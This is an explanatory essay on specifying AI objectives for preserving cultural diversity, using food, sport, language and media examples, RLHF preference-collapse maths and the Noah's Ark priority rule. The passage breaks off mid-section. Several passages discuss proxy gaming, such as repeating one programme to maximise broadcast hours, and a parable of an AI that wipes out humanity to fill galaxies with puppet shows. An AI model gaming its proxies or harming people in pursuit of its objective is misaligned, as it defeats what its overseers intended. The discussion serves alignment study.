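# Can an AI Preserve Cultural Diversity? Specifying a Target for Cuisine, Sport, Languages and Mass Media

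## What would have to be preserved, and how an AI is given an aim

Cultural diversity is the variety in what people make, do and use together and learn from one another, such as the food they cook, the games they play, the languages they speak and the programmes they watch. Much of that variety lies in forms that only a few people practise. AI systems now write, translate, recommend and answer questions for a very large public, so their developers have some influence over which forms that public encounters. Whether developers could build an AI that protects the whole range, including the least practised forms, depends on what exactly would have to survive and on how an AI is given an aim.

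### Four small cultural forms

A cultural form is anything people make, do or use together that they learn from others, such as a dish, a game, a language or a broadcast genre. A niche form is a cultural form with few practitioners or little written or recorded trace. A form can meet only one of these conditions. A game may have thirty players and many scholarly books about it, while a village way of curing fish may have hundreds of practitioners and nothing written about it. A shortage of practitioners is usually the more pressing problem for the people involved, but the missing trace matters more for an AI that learns from text and recordings.

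Funazushi is a fermented fish dish from the shores of Lake Biwa in Japan. Makers salt carp from the lake, pack it in cooked rice and leave it to ferment, often for a year or more. Preserving funazushi mostly means preserving a skill, along with a supply of the right fish. One household can do this alone, and the dish could even disappear for some years and return if somebody still remembers how to make it and the lake still has the carp.

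Nobody can keep a sport going alone. Ulama, from Mexico's Pacific coast, descends from a ballgame that peoples across Mesoamerica played long before the Spanish came. AP's *How a 3,400-year-old ballgame survives in Mexico against all odds* (2026) describes five cousins in a Sinaloa village, aged 8 to 13, playing it with a 3.2-kilogram rubber ball that only their hips may touch. María Herrera, whose late husband played, teaches the game to her grandchildren. Ulama needs opponents, rules that both sides accept, and a ball. Craftsmen in the Sinaloa mountains still make the balls by hand, and players struggle to get them, according to *Cum a fost salvat de la dispariție ulama, jocul străvechi al mayașilor*, a retelling of the AP story in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea. The game's survival has also depended on local conditions. The Spanish banned it and ordered the destruction of its courts,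 and it lasted only in the northwest, where Jesuit-led colonisation was milder and Catholic festivals made room for it.

A language needs more people to keep it going than a sport, which needs a few opponents, or a cuisine, which one person can cook alone. Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, has a few thousand speakers at most, and they also speak German. They can easily use German with each other instead, and a family can stop passing Lower Sorbian on without anyone deciding to.

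BBC Alba, a television channel in Scottish Gaelic, depends on an audience and on public funding every year. One budget decision could close it and a later one could reopen it, whereas a language that has died out is rarely so easy to revive.

So "preserve it" means something different in each case, and it can mean several things even within one case. AP mentions versions of the Mesoamerican game played with the forearm or with a mallet. TRT Español's *Reviven un juego de pelota ancestral que figura en libros sagrados* cites research led by the art historian Manuel Aguilar-Moreno, who found that ulama has no formalised rules and that communities play it differently. Anyone who asked an AI to preserve ulama would have to say whether they meant each village's rules, the hip game in general, or the arrangement by which a grandmother teaches children on a dirt field. Tourism paid for much of the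 revival, but many players worry that an "exotic" image damages the tradition. Emilie Carreón, who directs a project to study and play the game at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), told AP that people must stop thinking of it as a "living fossil". She is asking for what may be called a living practice, which people still carry out and teach, rather than a record of one.

### Diversity within groups and between them

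Someone who knew what counted as one form would still have to define "more diverse", because variety can rise in one sense and fall in another.

In a hypothetical example, two valleys have equal populations. Everyone in the first eats one kind of fermented fish, and everyone in the second eats another. After a road opens between them, half the people in each valley come to eat one fish and half the other. Later a supermarket arrives with three imported products. In both valleys, a third of the people switch to each product, and the two old dishes disappear. A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two people picked at random eat different things.

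| | Two people from the same valley | One person from each valley | Two people from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the road | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After the road | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the supermarket | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The first column measures diversity within a group, which is the variety open to one person or society. Diversity between groups is how much one society differs from another, measured here as the second column minus the first. When the road opens, diversity within each valley rises from 0 to 1/2, while diversity between the valleys falls from 1 to 0. Everyone keeps their old dish and gains a new one, but a traveller who crosses the pass no longer finds different food on the other side. The pooled figure in the last column stays the same.

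The supermarket row is more troubling because both the within-valley and pooled figures rise even though both niche forms disappear. An AI told to raise either figure would count this as success.

Ulama already shows an effect similar to the road's. A UNAM player told TRT Español that the game differs between Sinaloa, Nayarit and the south, and that her club plays an adaptation drawn from several places. That gives students in Mexico City a game they did not have. If the adaptation also caught on in the villages, ulama might gain players and lose its regional differences in the same decade. Whether that would be a good trade is a question of values, and any aim given to an AI has to state or imply an answer.

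### Hand-written and learned objectives

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that a training process or a search is set up to increase. Value specification means stating what an AI should pursue in a form it can act on, and there are broadly two ways to do it.

The direct way to give an AI an aim is to write the objective by hand. A programmer might define a score equal to the number of hours of Gaelic television broadcast each week and have the system choose the plan that scores highest. But a channel could get the highest score by repeating one programme all night. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, used the film *Fantasia* to make the same point in a 2017 talk. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical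 value misspecification argument*, quotes Soares's diagnosis that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Hours of television are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Every practical objective contains proxies, because nobody can measure "Gaelic is doing well" directly. Viewing figures are another proxy. A football match with Gaelic commentary may attract many viewers who know no Gaelic, and the figures will rise whether or not any of them learns a word. A proxy can work well as long as nobody pushes too hard to maximize it, but a system that searches for whatever raises the number also finds methods that do nothing for the language.

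The indirect way is to infer the objective from human data. For chatbots the usual recipe starts with comparisons. A language model produces two answers to the same request, say for something to cook with lake carp, and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of such judgements, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score that agrees with them. In the standard set-up, if answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

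1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time. A one-point lead for A predicts that they will choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. The engineers then train the original language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

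The great attraction of this procedure is that nobody has to write down what a good answer is. But the reward model is a proxy too. It stands in for the raters' choices, which stand in for what is actually good, and a rater who has never heard of funazushi may well mark down an answer that recommends it. The reward model also combines the preferences of people who disagree into a single score. In practice the two routes mix, since a company can write principles in plain language and have a model judge answers by them.

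### Why leaving something out might matter so much

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some have argued for years that a nearly right objective could be almost as bad as a wrong one. This view rests on two claims, both of which are arguments that no experiment has established.

One is the complexity of value. A reference page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion took place, states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given thing. The thesis is that human values have no short program and do not reduce to pleasure, survival, or any handful of rules. The page reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression, and adventure and novelty. The list ends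 in "etc.", which the page calls the tricky part. Nothing on it mentions the survival of a particular language or game, so a machine given only this list would protect a language such as Lower Sorbian, if at all, as a by-product of something else. The page allows that perhaps only a manageable set of values matters morally.

The other claim is that value is fragile, so that losing even a small part of the specification could spoil the whole result. LessWrong compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the intended friend. The best-known statement of the claim is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the dislike of repetition. Such a mind might find the single best experience available and replay it forever.

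Yudkowsky rejects the obvious objection that anything intelligent would get bored, and his argument depends mostly on this step. Any efficient agent has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far, but after enough exploration it can settle on the best option for good. *In Praise of Boredom* argues that evolution may have given humans their taste for novelty as a means of exploring, and that they now want a steady trickle of new things for its own sake. A machine would have that taste only if somebody put it there. Yudkowsky admits that *Value is Fragile* does not set out the full case, which he says runs through three quarters of his earlier posts.

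The worry extends beyond runaway machines. *No Easy Eutopia*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that a single flaw, easy to introduce by accident, could remove much of the future's value even in a world of abundance where people mostly get what they want for themselves.

This helps less with cultural diversity than it first appears to. Boredom concerns repetition over time, so a machine with a strong taste for novelty might invent a new ball game every week and make no effort to preserve one that is 3,400 years old. Variety is not enough by itself either. Soares illustrates this with a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to his and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI wipes out humanity and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which no two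 utterances are alike, and there is no audience. That universe would score very high on most measures of diversity. So if the fragility argument is right, neither a term for novelty nor a term for variety could replace a term for living practices, and a designer could easily include the first two and think that was enough.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) raises a serious objection. Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero, so they show little about the effect of small errors. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory leaves it out, and a person writing down human values from memory might likewise leave something out. Grace thinks that if machines learn values about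 as well as they have learned faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to live with.

As a case against hand-written lists, the fragility argument survives Grace's objection quite well, and she more or less concedes this. It looks much weaker as a case against learned objectives. But faces are easier to learn than niche cultural forms, because every photograph of a face has a nose in it, whereas very little of what people have written or filmed has ulama in it. Grace observes that what a system learns gets closer to the real thing with more data, but for a niche form there may not be more data. Her objection is strongest for values that nearly everyone displays all the time, so it applies less well to niche forms, which few people practise.

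Another dispute is about what a trained model has acquired when it gives sensible answers. Barnett thinks the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values, because nobody could code them from scratch, and he thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at telling good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always expected advanced systems to predict human judgements, and that getting something into a system's preferences was a different and harder problem than getting it into its predictions. For example, a model may describe funazushi accurately to anyone who asks and still never suggest it to someone with a carp to cook.

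People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some would write the target down, stating which kinds of variety count and how much, so that others can inspect and dispute it. Others would have the AI learn the target from people, because they think no list will ever be complete. Many advocates for small languages and traditions would leave the decision to the communities that speak or practise them, which could use AI or refuse it. Still others would not aim at preservation at all. They argue that cultures have always changed, mixed and died out, and that the people who live in them should be free to let that happen.

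## The view that the target should be written down

People who want the target written down claim that even an incomplete written target lets people do things they cannot do with one that exists only inside a trained model. They do not have to believe that anyone could finish the list. Frankena's list of what people value ended in "etc.", and an inventory of dishes, games, languages and broadcasters would have to end the same way.

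Suppose an official in eastern Germany wants to know whether an AI system's aims cover Lower Sorbian. If the aims are written in a document, she can search it. A Sorbian teacher who thinks the entry is wrong can object to a particular line, the treasury can budget for it, and everyone can see what changed when somebody corrects it. If the aims exist only as the weights of a reward model, the official has to try hundreds of requests and compare the scores. A low score for an answer in Lower Sorbian might mean that the raters disliked the language, had never seen it, or disliked something else in the answer. Retraining might fix the fault, but it might also change the scores on requests nobody has checked.

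The case for an inventory holds even if its writers are not wise, as long as their mistakes are easy to find. Real lists are a fair test of whether such mistakes are easy to find.

### Two lists from Google Research

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Vocabulary of Culture with thirteen topics in three domains. Cultural Production, or what people make, contains fashion, cuisines, architectural spaces, and performance and art. Behavior and Practices, or how people act, contains rituals, events such as weddings and festivals, and sports. Knowledge and Values, or what people think and believe, contains values, norms, history, important figures, communication and beliefs. Most topics are divided further into facets. Communication, for example, covers written language, oral language, dialects and idioms.

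To build the vocabulary, the team collected cultural elements from prominent benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, sorted them into groups and used a language model to suggest sub-categories. They also reviewed how anthropologists, sociologists and linguists divide up culture. Then they reconciled the two lists, and some team members from different disciplines criticised the drafts. They worked mostly through thought experiments about cultures defined by place, and they call the result illustrative, not exhaustive.

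The vocabulary exists to test AI models on three capabilities. Cultural sensing is noticing that a request depends on culture, as "What is a typical breakfast dish?" does and a question about the boiling point of water does not. Cultural scoping is working out whose culture the request concerns. The user may name a place or mention a dish such as poriyal, which points to a Tamil context. Clues can also conflict, as when a user writes "flat" for a home but connects from an American address. When nothing settles the matter, the model should admit the ambiguity instead of falling back on Western assumptions.

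Cultural fluency is the ability to give a good answer once the model has the right context. The answer should be accurate and reasonably complete, reflect the variety within a culture, and suit the people concerned in tone and content. For example, an answer about Indian breakfasts should include parathas in the north and idli or dosa in the south. Dev and colleagues propose ways to measure all this but report no scores for any model.

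The vocabulary sets a target for what an AI knows and says, which would help somebody on the shore of Lake Biwa who asks what to do with a carp. But a model could pass every test of what it knows and says about funazushi in the year that the last household stops making it. A target for preservation would also need facts about the form itself, such as how many people make it, how old they are and whether anybody is learning to make it.

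A team that shares two members with the first published another list in the same month. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them, among other things, to rank ten categories of culture by how sensitive they are for AI to depict. Five of the categories come from the thesaurus of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency: books and press, audiovisual and interactive media, sports and recreation, visual arts and crafts, and cultural and natural heritage. The other five are UNESCO's domains of intangible heritage, which consists of practices rather than objects: oral traditions and expressions; performing arts; traditional craftsmanship and design; rituals, festivals and other social customs; and knowledge and practices about nature and the universe.

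| | Vocabulary of Dev and colleagues | UNESCO-derived categories in van Liemt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Funazushi | Cuisines | No heading; craftsmanship or knowledge of nature might cover it |
| Ulama | Sports | Sports and recreation |
| Lower Sorbian | Communication | No heading of its own; oral traditions and expressions comes closest |
| BBC Alba | No heading; films come under performance and art, celebrities under important figures | Audiovisual and interactive media |

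Each list omits a subject that the other covers. The UNESCO-derived categories have two headings for mass media and none for food, although people in the same survey named feijoada in Brazil and harees in the United Arab Emirates among the things that mattered most in their culture. The Google vocabulary covers food, sport and language well, but it has no category for television channels themselves or for newspapers. An AI that worked from it might learn a lot about Gaelic films and singers but nothing about the channel that employs the singers.

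This is partly evidence against writing things down, since two informed groups at one company both left out something large. But finding the omissions took a few minutes with the two lists side by side, and fixing each would take one line, which is more or less what supporters of an inventory promise.

### From a list to a decision

A list with every form on it still does not settle what to do when there is money for only some of them. Economists who study conservation have worked on the same problem for species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for all the animals and derived a rule for who boards first. In words, it is

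priority = (distinctiveness + direct value) × gain in survival probability ÷ cost.

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains the terms. Distinctiveness is how different a species is from the others, which a biologist might measure by how long ago it last shared an ancestor with another species. Direct value is everything else people get from the species, such as the cuteness of pandas or the usefulness of goats. The gain is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and the cost is that of the project.

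Keeping the first two terms apart matters a good deal, because otherwise funding tends to go to the most appealing species. In an earlier paper, *What to preserve*, Weitzman complained that people who defend the whooping crane in the name of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Those may be good reasons to save a crane, but they are not about diversity, which he took to be a measure of dissimilarity. Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) gives the example of the sand skink, a small Florida lizard that was on the list of endangered species but was not large, furry or feathered, the traits that seemed to attract most of the funding.

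Here are two invented cultural forms. One is a ball game unlike any other, which few people care about. The other is a much-loved dumpling that closely resembles the next province's dumplings.

| | Distinctiveness | Direct value | Gain in survival probability | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball game | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | (8 + 2) × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 |
| Dumpling | 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 | (1 + 6) × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.7 |

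The game ranks first, although it is the less popular form. Both projects buy the same gain per unit of money, 0.1, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the value terms. If the planner had counted only direct value, the game would have lost, scoring 0.2 to the dumpling's 0.6. This is why the rule appeals to people worried about niche forms.

Readers can also see exactly how sensitive the answer is to the scores. If the game's true distinctiveness is 5 rather than 8, the two forms tie at 0.7, so a critic who thinks 8 is too high knows how far she has to argue it down. She can also object to the scale itself, because adding distinctiveness to popularity assumes a rate of exchange between them. No fact about the world supplies that rate, but whoever writes the rule has to state it.

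The distinctiveness term suits languages best, because linguists have family trees for them. But even a language's score depends on which of its relatives are still spoken. Lower Sorbian would count as more distinctive if Upper Sorbian, a close relative that people still speak, disappeared. Nobody has a comparable tree for fermented fish or television channels, and diversity indices, the formulas that condense a whole collection into one figure, have their own failures.

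Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014) point out in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* that the best policy in Weitzman's problem is extreme. Noah fully protects the species at the top of the ranking, partially protects at most one other, and leaves the rest unprotected. With a budget of 3, the ball game would get its full 1, the dumpling the remaining 2, and any form below it nothing. They add that this result depends on each further gain costing the same as the last. The cost of protecting threatened Australian birds rises as the risk of extinction approaches zero, and where costs rise like that, it may be better to spread the money.

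The original rule also treats each species as if it lived alone. Once species affect one another's chances, the ranking can reverse, and a planner who wants both a predator and its prey may do best to protect the prey. Ulama similarly depends on the men who make the balls. If a ball-making craft has a combined value of 6, a gain of 0.1 and a cost of 1, it scores 0.6 by itself, below the invented game's 1.0. Suppose, though, that raising the craft's chances by 0.1 also raises the game's by 0.05, while supporting the game directly does nothing for the craft. The craft project is then worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1, so it should come first. An inventory that listed sports and crafts in separate chapters, with no link between them, would wrongly rank the game first.

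The economist's approach is in some tension with the one at Google. Dev and colleagues argue that a single number often fails to capture something as many-sided as cultural intelligence. They would combine measurements differently for different purposes, and they note that a developer launching a model in one country might give less weight to global diversity. Someone dividing a budget can't keep the measure many-sided, because they must eventually fund one project over another. But Dev and colleagues have a point about purposes. A national broadcaster and a world heritage fund should probably use different weights, and a small form that does well under one set could vanish under the other.

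### A contested word and an incomplete record

Many scholars would object before the arithmetic began. Van Liemt and colleagues call culture an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people still dispute its proper definition. One German respondent in their study described culture as art, music and similar offerings within the framework of a nation, whereas a Nigerian respondent called it the total way of life of a group, including "language, dressing, food and so on". Someone drawing up a list from the German answer would have no reason to include funazushi.

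Dev and colleagues reply by setting aside the dispute and asking only what an AI needs in order to be tested. This works quite well for individual entries, because two people who disagree about what culture is can still agree that a dish exists and that eleven households make it. It works less well for the headings and weights, where a choice between "art and music" and "way of life" determines what people look for. Van Liemt and colleagues also worry that breaking culture into features that can be listed and collected encourages stereotypes and separates the features from their history. Carreón's objection to calling ulama a "living fossil" is similar. A list could record who teaches the game and where, but list-makers will always find it easier to record the rules.

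A more practical difficulty, and probably the worst one for niche forms, is that lists depend on what somebody has already documented. The Google vocabulary was built partly from existing benchmarks, and so from what earlier researchers had thought worth testing. To fill in actual dishes and games, the Google paper suggests using databases such as Wikidata, then questioning language models, then working directly with communities. It acknowledges that Wikidata has gaps for under-represented cultures, that language models invent things, and that both reflect only what people have already digitised. A village's way of curing fish that nobody has written about could be added only through community work, which is the slowest and most expensive of the three.

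UNESCO's heritage lists have a related bias, towards forms with sponsors. The three lists are a representative list, a list of practices in urgent need of safeguarding, and a register of good safeguarding practices (AP report in Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 the committee considered 53 nominations for the representative list. The Embassy of Italy in Abuja (2025) puts the total at 788 elements in 150 countries, but AP gives the same figure for the representative list alone.

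Getting on to the representative list takes organisation. China had been seeking a place for its food since 2011, according to NDTV Profit's *UNESCO Recognises Chinese Cuisine As Intangible Cultural Heritage, Here's What It Means*, and got it in December 2026. A culinary association, a food-culture institute, an academy, a magazine and the country's embassies backed Italy's bid. The Embassy of Italy in Asmara (2025) announced its success alongside record food exports of 68 billion euros. Pier Luigi Petrillo, who worked on the Italian campaign, told Sky TG24 in *Patrimonio immateriale Unesco, le scelte per il 2026* (2026) that food had become a much stronger tool of cultural diplomacy than monuments. He may well be right, but a dish that is useful for diplomacy is seldom the one most likely to die out, so an AI that treated the representative list as its target would put a lot of effort into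 food that is in no danger.

Supporters of a written target can answer that the bias is at least visible. Anyone can count how many entries come from rich countries or have fewer than a hundred practitioners. Supporters can also direct the AI to the urgent list and set aside part of the budget for finding unlisted forms. I would not be surprised if that search did more for niche forms than any refinement of the formula, though nobody has tested this.

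Perry (2013), in *The precautionary principle, uncertainty and the Noah's Ark problem*, argues that ranking by economic value leads decision makers with incomplete information into risky choices. He says they should instead minimise the maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's outcome and that of the best available policy in the same circumstances, and the planner picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. For species, he concludes that planners should aim at the resilience of whole ecosystems. The cultural equivalent might be to protect the conditions that many forms share, such as a clean lake, a village school, or a field where children can play, without first deciding which forms deserve it. This is still an explicit target that officials could budget for, but it gives up the protection of each listed form that made an inventory attractive to a speaker of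 Lower Sorbian.

### Where Italian cuisine begins and ends

Some cultural forms have no agreed boundary, which makes them hard to list even when documents are plentiful. On 10 December 2025, UNESCO's committee, meeting in New Delhi, voted unanimously to list Italian cuisine. Aglieri Rinella (2025), in *Italian cuisine, a national pride*, reports that it was the first national cuisine to be recognised in full. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a whole national cuisine, because The Straits Times' *Chinese cuisine gains landmark UNESCO recognition* includes traditional Mexican cuisine and Japanese washoku among earlier entries.

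UNESCO's listing of Italian cuisine dwelt on habits such as the long Sunday lunch and grandmothers teaching children to fold tortellini, and singled out no famous dishes or regional specialities, according to Al Jazeera's *'A gesture of love'* (2025). Italy's ambassador to UNESCO, Liborio Stellino, writes in Grazia's *La cucina italiana appartiene al mondo* that the cuisine is an open, mixed mosaic of local differences with no single code. The Local's *Four myths about 'traditional' Italian food you can stop believing* (2021) notes that many cooks and historians find it hard to define one national food culture. Italy unified only in 1861, and the cooking of Friuli, on the Austrian and Slovenian border, has little in common with that of Sicily.

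The age of the food is in dispute too. *Is there no such thing as Italian cuisine?* (2025), on QOSHE, reports the view of Alberto Grandi, a food historian at the University of Parma, that Italian cuisine as people now know it is only a few decades old. He told CNN that it "really is more American than it is Italian". His claims that carbonara and tiramisù are post-war inventions caused an uproar, which *Why claims Italian cuisine is a 'modern invention' have angered Italy* (Marchetti, 2023) attributes to how closely Italians tie food to identity. A Roman restaurateur in TRT World's *Beyond pizza* instead credits centuries of mothers and grandmothers, and says every family has its own recipe, "with nothing written down". Luca Cesari, another historian, tells SBS in *Italian food historian cooks up carbonara controversy* that carbonara has had hundreds of versions.

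Most of this quarrel is irrelevant to the listing as UNESCO worded it. If the target protects a grandmother teaching a child, it hardly matters whether the recipe dates from 1450 or 1950. The date would matter a great deal if the target gave extra weight to old forms, because carbonara's funding would then depend on Grandi's dates. Whoever writes the target down has to choose between living practice and age. I think they should choose living practice, since age is easy to exaggerate and is a poor predictor of whether anyone will cook the dish next year.

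The lack of clear boundaries between entries is a bigger problem for the priority rule. There is no sensible figure for the gain in survival probability of "Italian cuisine", which will survive whatever UNESCO does, but one valley's cheese could disappear without changing that entry. Splitting entries creates the opposite problem, because a region that registers one dumpling as twenty varieties gets twenty lines in the budget. Ulama has different rules in each community, so it could be one entry or several.

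The usual solution is to nest entries inside one another. UNESCO already does this by accident, since it listed Neapolitan pizza-making years before the cuisine that contains it. China's nomination is more detailed and includes Lanzhou beef noodles, mudfish trapping and Xuzhou's habit of eating mutton in summer. The Google vocabulary has levels for domain, topic and facet. With nested entries, a planner can check whether a part is dying out while the whole is safe, and can count a shared value once instead of twenty times. People will still disagree about where one part stops and the next begins, but they will be disagreeing about a specific boundary.

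The people who could challenge a written list may not get the chance. Stellino recalls that the Indian delegate closed the Italian case with the words "I see no objections... Adopted!" Sky TG24 reports that a year later, in Xiamen, China, the committee approved China's entry without discussion. The people who checked the Google vocabulary were some of its own authors. Even if anyone can challenge a list, people in the fish-curing village may not do so for years, because they may not know it exists.

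## The view that the target should be learned from people

People can influence a learned target without knowing that a list exists. A woman who salts carp beside Lake Biwa may never hear of Google's vocabulary of culture, but if she is shown two answers about what to do with the fish, the one she picks goes into the data. People who want the target learned think this is the only realistic way to cover the whole range of cultural forms, because no committee could name them all and people show what they value whenever they choose. Respondents to van Liemt and colleagues' survey named dishes even though its categories left out food.

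A learned target can also generalise. Suppose raters in many places prefer an answer that mentions the local way of curing fish to one that suggests tinned tuna. A reward model trained on their choices might learn the pattern and give a high score to an answer that mentions the cured fish of a village no rater has heard of. An inventory would cover that village only if someone had added it. Developers can also update a learned target by collecting new comparisons when tastes change.

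But a comparison records very little. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that it omits the rater's reasons, how strongly she feels, any difference between her own taste and her view of the public good, and anything she wanted that neither answer offered. With small traditions, private taste and views of the public good often differ. Someone may hate the smell of fermented carp and still want the dish to survive, but her choice between two dinner suggestions will count only against it.

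### How pooling shrinks a minority

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about what to cook with lake carp. Answer A suggests frying it, and answer B suggests funazushi. Ninety-five raters prefer A and five prefer B.

The odds in favour of A are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. In the standard reward model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, those odds equal *e* raised to the gap between the two scores, so the gap is ln(19), about 2.94. At this stage, the scores still represent the 95-to-5 split accurately.

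Next, engineers train the language model against those scores, and a number called β sets how heavy the penalty for drifting is. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work from the known solution to this problem (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure). The best possible model takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by *e* raised to the answer's score divided by β, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the starting probabilities cancel out, and

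odds of A to B = e^(2.94/β) = 19^(1/β).

At β = 1 the odds against B are 19 to 1, so B gets 5 per cent of the answers, the same as its share of the raters. Halving the penalty to β = 0.5 squares the odds to 361 to 1, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged, and B gets 1 answer in 362, about 0.28 per cent.

With no penalty, a model that simply maximises the score will always choose the answer most raters prefer, even if the majority is narrow. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an answer preferred by 51 per cent of raters, which scores only slightly higher than the alternative. They call the disappearance of the minority answer preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these training methods, adds that it most affects groups with little preference data.

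Even starting odds were a generous assumption for a niche form. A model trained on a great deal of text about fried fish and very little about funazushi will start out strongly favouring A, and those starting odds multiply the raters' odds.

| B's share before training | B's share after training, β = 1 | B's share after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 0.031% |
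| 1% | 0.053% | 0.0028% |

Uneven starting probabilities seem to be normal. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a longer text is less probable than a shorter one, other things being equal.

Low penalties are normal too. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used β = 0.05 in nearly all their runs of one common method. At that setting the formula gives odds of 19 to the twentieth power, which would leave B with practically nothing. Real training seldom gets that far because engineers usually stop it early. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early helps, but point out that training is still moving the model toward the wrong target.

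Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the best possible model gives B a probability of exactly 5 per cent, whatever the starting model. When the bonus applied to every answer, the smaller of their two models began to produce text that hardly read as language. So they restricted the bonus to answers to which the starting model already gives a fairly high probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. The gap between the reward model's preferences and the language model's output then fell by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other. This is an improvement, but the starting model might well give an answer in Lower Sorbian a low probability, and the bonus would then not protect it.

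### When the raters' backgrounds are missing

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) goes beyond the simple case of two answers and one split to analyze what happens with many answers and many kinds of rater. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes how Nigerian English speakers explained chicken as "what we use to eat our jollof rice" around Christmas, while American English speakers described a fast food that can be made into strips. Someone from either group could reasonably mark down the other's answer, and the reward model would receive only the mark.

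Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited data and raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

This differs from majority rule and sometimes favours a minority. For example, 60 raters might prefer fried carp to funazushi and funazushi to packet soup, while the other 40 put funazushi first, packet soup second and fried carp last. Fried carp wins 60 per cent of the votes against each rival, so its count is 60. Funazushi wins 40 per cent against fried carp and 100 per cent against the soup, which average to a count of 70, so it ranks first even though most raters prefer fried carp. If the developers had left the soup out, fried carp would have won. A small form's score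 can therefore depend on which other answers were in the pool.

People can also gain under this rule by misstating what they like. If the 60 fans of fried carp pretend to like funazushi least, funazushi's count drops to 40 and fried carp wins. A well-staffed campaign like the one behind Italian cuisine could organise this more easily than a village could.

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it means some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

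The same could easily happen to a language. Suppose 95 people each lose 1 point of satisfaction when an assistant mentions Lower Sorbian lessons, and five people who want to speak to their grandmothers each gain 100. The average gain is (500 − 95) ÷ 100, or 4.05 points. If those five gained only 2 points each, there would be an average loss of 0.85. But in both cases the comparisons are 95 to 5 against mentioning the lessons, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which is a serious problem for the idea that choices reveal what people value. They also warn that a system that favoured the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

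They propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, with a wide range where hidden context seems to matter. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The new model could detect from the choices alone that context was missing. On trick questions, avoiding answers whose range extended to low scores then cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 25 per cent to 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

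For a niche form, detecting disagreement is the useful half of the method. An answer that five people love and 95 dislike would show a wide range, and a developer could find out who the five are. But a risk-averse system like the one in the test would avoid funazushi because people disagree about it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means training or designing AI to serve people whose values differ, without averaging those values into one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds, and an AI would treat funazushi very differently under each.

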